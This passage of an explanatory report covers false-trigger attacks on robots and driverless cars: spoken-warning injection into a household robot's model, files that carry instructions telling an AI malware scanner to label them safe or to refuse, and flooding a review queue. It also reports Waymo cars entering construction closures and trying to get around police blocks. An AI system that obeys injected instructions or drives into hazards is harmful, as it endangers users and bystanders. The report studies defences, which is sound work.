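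A false spoken warning is less likely to stop a robot if background speech doesn't reach the model that chooses its actions. In tests on a simulated household robot, the attack succeeded less often when the operator's commands came through a separate text channel. Instructions to distrust what the robot heard also made it ignore genuine alerts. Separating the channels can block genuine warnings too, such as a stranger shouting "stop" after seeing a child behind the robot. Developers could send such warnings to a separate safety controller that slows the robot while it checks its surroundings. An attacker could then still slow the robot but would have more trouble stopping it.

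Text is harder to keep out when the model's job is to read it. For malware scanners, Cohen recommends putting the suspicious file in a clearly marked block and instructing the model to treat everything inside as data. This should help when a file contains instructions to label it safe. It seems less useful against text meant to cause a refusal, since Cohen also explains that the guardrail evaluates the input as a whole, wherever the forbidden material appears. The guardrail may still block the model's answer even if the model treats the text only as evidence.

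Cohen's other recommendation deals with this problem better. If a model refuses to analyse a file, the software should record no result and pass the file to another check, such as a conventional scanner, an isolated test computer or a person. The file should stay out of use until that check is complete. An attacker can still delay the file but can't use the refusal to get it approved. Ordinary detection tools could still flag the sample that Cohen examined.

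The second check can become a bottleneck. Suppose a company scans 10,000 files a day, its model refuses 1 percent of them, and a person needs 15 minutes to review each refusal. That is 25 hours of work a day. An attacker could raise it to 125 hours by submitting another 400 files that the model refuses. Automatic checks should therefore come first, leaving people only the doubtful cases. Cohen also recommends treating text designed to manipulate a scanner as a warning sign in itself. That would help sort the queue, though a security researcher's harmless test file might contain the same text.

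### Why less caution is not a defence

The simplest way to reduce needless stops is to make the system harder to stop in general. This reduces both accidental false positives and attacks, but the system will miss more real hazards. Waymo's recent trouble on California's freeways shows that a company can also be penalised when its cars fail to stop.

On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymos entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on a San Francisco freeway, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) reports that officers had to block it with their cruisers.

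On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after incidents in construction zones, calling the cars an "imminent hazard". The agency noted that similar incidents had happened in May and that Waymo had already taken corrective action, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo said the incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. The ban covers passenger service and driverless testing, and will last until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem. Waymo also suspended freeway service in other states, its second pause that year, but its cars still run on surface streets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

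There is no sign that Waymo had made its cars less cautious to defeat pranksters. According to Freedom Bunker, Waymo said in its recall filing after the May incidents that the cars might enter construction zones because they failed to recognise them or were "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". If so, some cars entered one danger while trying to avoid another, and the problem can't be described simply as too much or too little caution.

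The same applies to the cone protests. Engineers could teach a car to give less weight to all cones, which would make it harder to disable but more likely to drive into roadworks. They could instead teach it to recognise a cone on its own hood, which moves with the car. This wouldn't change how the car responds to cones on the road. Even then, the car shouldn't drive on if the cone blocks a sensor it needs.

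### Offences, police and the protest argument

Laws against blocking a car can deter some people without changing how the car drives. In California, pedestrians may not unnecessarily stop or delay traffic in a crosswalk. Another state law makes it a misdemeanour to wilfully and maliciously obstruct a person's free movement on a street. This could cover blocking a robotaxi with a passenger inside. It applies less easily to an empty one, unless prosecutors point to the people stuck behind it. Keeping a passenger from leaving could also amount to false imprisonment.

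Putting a cone on the hood is harder to classify. California prohibits tampering with a vehicle without the owner's consent, and a prosecutor could argue that disabling a car is tampering. The defence could reply that the cone neither changed nor damaged the car. In England and Wales, it is an offence to wilfully obstruct a highway without lawful excuse, and a more serious offence to intentionally cause danger to road users, for instance by putting something on a road or interfering with a vehicle.

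Damage is usually easier to prove than obstruction, because someone who blocks a car for five minutes leaves less evidence. In 2024, San Francisco prosecutors charged a man accused of slashing tyres on 17 Waymo cars. Waymo also sued two people that year, one over slashed tyres and one over an alleged deliberate collision.

Companies also have new legal duties. A 2025 Texas law requires them to get state authorisation before operating driverless vehicles commercially. Under California's new regulations, police can report a driverless car's traffic violation to its manufacturer through a "notice of noncompliance", which the company must pass on to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer saw a clear danger of injury. These measures deal with bad driving by the car, so they don't help a passenger whose attacker stops the car by standing in front of it.

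Activists can argue that peaceful obstruction is protest. Safe Street Rebel tried to choose empty cars, left them undamaged and objected to the companies whose cars it stopped. This argument offers limited legal protection in the United States. The Supreme Court wrote in *Cox v. Louisiana* (1965) that demonstrators have no right to cordon off a street and let through only people willing to listen to them. Authorities can restrict obstruction, but they can't punish it more harshly because they dislike the message.

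British courts have been more receptive in some cases. In *DPP v Ziegler* (2021), the UK Supreme Court restored the acquittals of four people who had blocked a road to a London arms fair for about an hour and a half. It held that even deliberate obstruction can have a lawful excuse if a conviction would interfere disproportionately with the right to protest. Stopping an empty robotaxi for ten minutes in a quiet street seems to fit that reasoning fairly well, but trapping a frightened passenger does not. A protester also can't easily predict whether an ambulance will need the road. Protest is therefore a stronger argument for a light penalty than for a general right to stop cars.

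### What California requires

California's new driverless-vehicle regulations, which the DMV adopted on 28 April 2026, define an immobilisation as a stop in an active travel lane when the car can't continue and someone has to retrieve or drive it, in person or remotely. The California State Assembly paper gives examples of immobilised cars from the 2023 cone protests and the 2025 blackout.

But the definition is narrower than these examples suggest. Most of the long stops during the blackout, and Doug Fulop's, would probably not count, because the cars drove on by themselves. Amina Green's also seems not to count if remote staff only advised the car and didn't take over the driving.

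For each immobilisation, companies must report how long the car was stopped, what they tried before someone took over, and whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle. They must also report whether several of their cars were immobilised at once, which would help reveal a shared failure. The Assembly paper's list of required details doesn't include whether somebody caused the stop on purpose.

Companies must also report certain sudden braking, including the kind of object the car detected. This could help reveal false obstacles, but it applies only to vehicles with testing permits, on roads with speed limits of at least 35 miles per hour. Braking counts only if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second and brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. A robotaxi stopped by a mirror on a city street with a lower speed limit would not appear in these reports.

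Before April, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a company's permit. It can now restrict where and when a fleet operates, how many cars it uses and in what weather. The freeway bar is one such restriction, and it left the rest of Waymo's service running. For a limited fault, this seems better than shutting down a whole fleet, which would also give an attacker more reason to provoke the regulator.

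### What the UN rules require

The UN's vehicle forum adopted new automated driving rules on 24 June 2026, Gardner (2026) reports, but Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force and countries can still object to it. A UN official quoted by CTV News expects the rules to take effect in January 2027. The United States, Canada and China don't belong to the agreement behind No. 185, but a parallel set of rules exists under another agreement. Countries would have to write those parallel rules into their own law, according to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*.

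The new rules require an automated car to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. According to UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), they rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its documented case that the car is safe, and monitoring on the road than on fixed pass-or-fail tests. This approach could include tests for stops that people trigger deliberately, but a manufacturer could also submit a long safety case that barely mentions such stops.

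Paragraph 6.1.2.3 of the draft regulation concerns unreasonable disruption to traffic. According to GlobalAutoRegs, proposed British guidance clarifies that a car may wait at an unprotected turn or slow for a traffic light, even if others have to adjust their speed. Waiting for a man who refuses to move would probably be acceptable too. It is less clear whether a car may stop for a reflection in a mirror, since it is reacting to something that isn't there. The guidance adds no obligations of its own.

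### Testing needless stops and missed hazards together

A company should test each version of its system against both deliberate false triggers and real hazards, with the same settings, and report the two results together. If it measures only needless stops, a car that fails to stop for real hazards can still get an excellent result.

Suppose the current version of a car stops needlessly in 60 percent of staged attacks and misses 0.2 percent of hazards. A new version stops in only 10 percent of attacks but misses 0.8 percent of hazards. If the fleet meets 1,000 attacks and 10,000 hazards a year, the new version prevents 500 needless stops but misses 60 more hazards. Assuming each needless stop costs $190, it saves $95,000, which is worthwhile only if a missed hazard costs less than about $1,600. The new version is a much worse choice because a car that misses a hazard might hit somebody.

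Missed hazards take many more tests to measure because they should be rare. If a car handles *n* independent test hazards without missing any, we can be about 95 percent confident that its true miss rate is below 3/*n*. Showing that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 tests without a miss. Much of this testing has to happen in simulation, with enough tests on real roads or tracks to check that the simulation is realistic.

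Disruption should be measured by more than the number of needless stops. A robot that keeps responding to false warnings may get as little done as one that has stopped, and a car that stands still for 20 minutes does more harm than one that pauses for five seconds. Responses to real hazards need a time limit. A system that waits for a second sensor to confirm a pedestrian, and brakes only after hitting them, has missed the hazard even if its log records a stop.

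The attacks used in testing should be updated whenever the defences change. Testers who know how a new filter works should try to get around it, since an attacker will eventually do the same. They should also combine false triggers with real hazards, for example by putting a dummy behind a projected image of a pedestrian. A car that ignores the image may also ignore the dummy, and testing the two separately would not reveal this.

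A proposal for the UN guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, asks manufacturers to represent a broad range of real-world behaviour by other road users. That range should include people who step in front of a car to see whether it will stop. Manufacturers could publish how often their cars stopped and how many hazards the cars missed, while keeping the details of successful attacks private.
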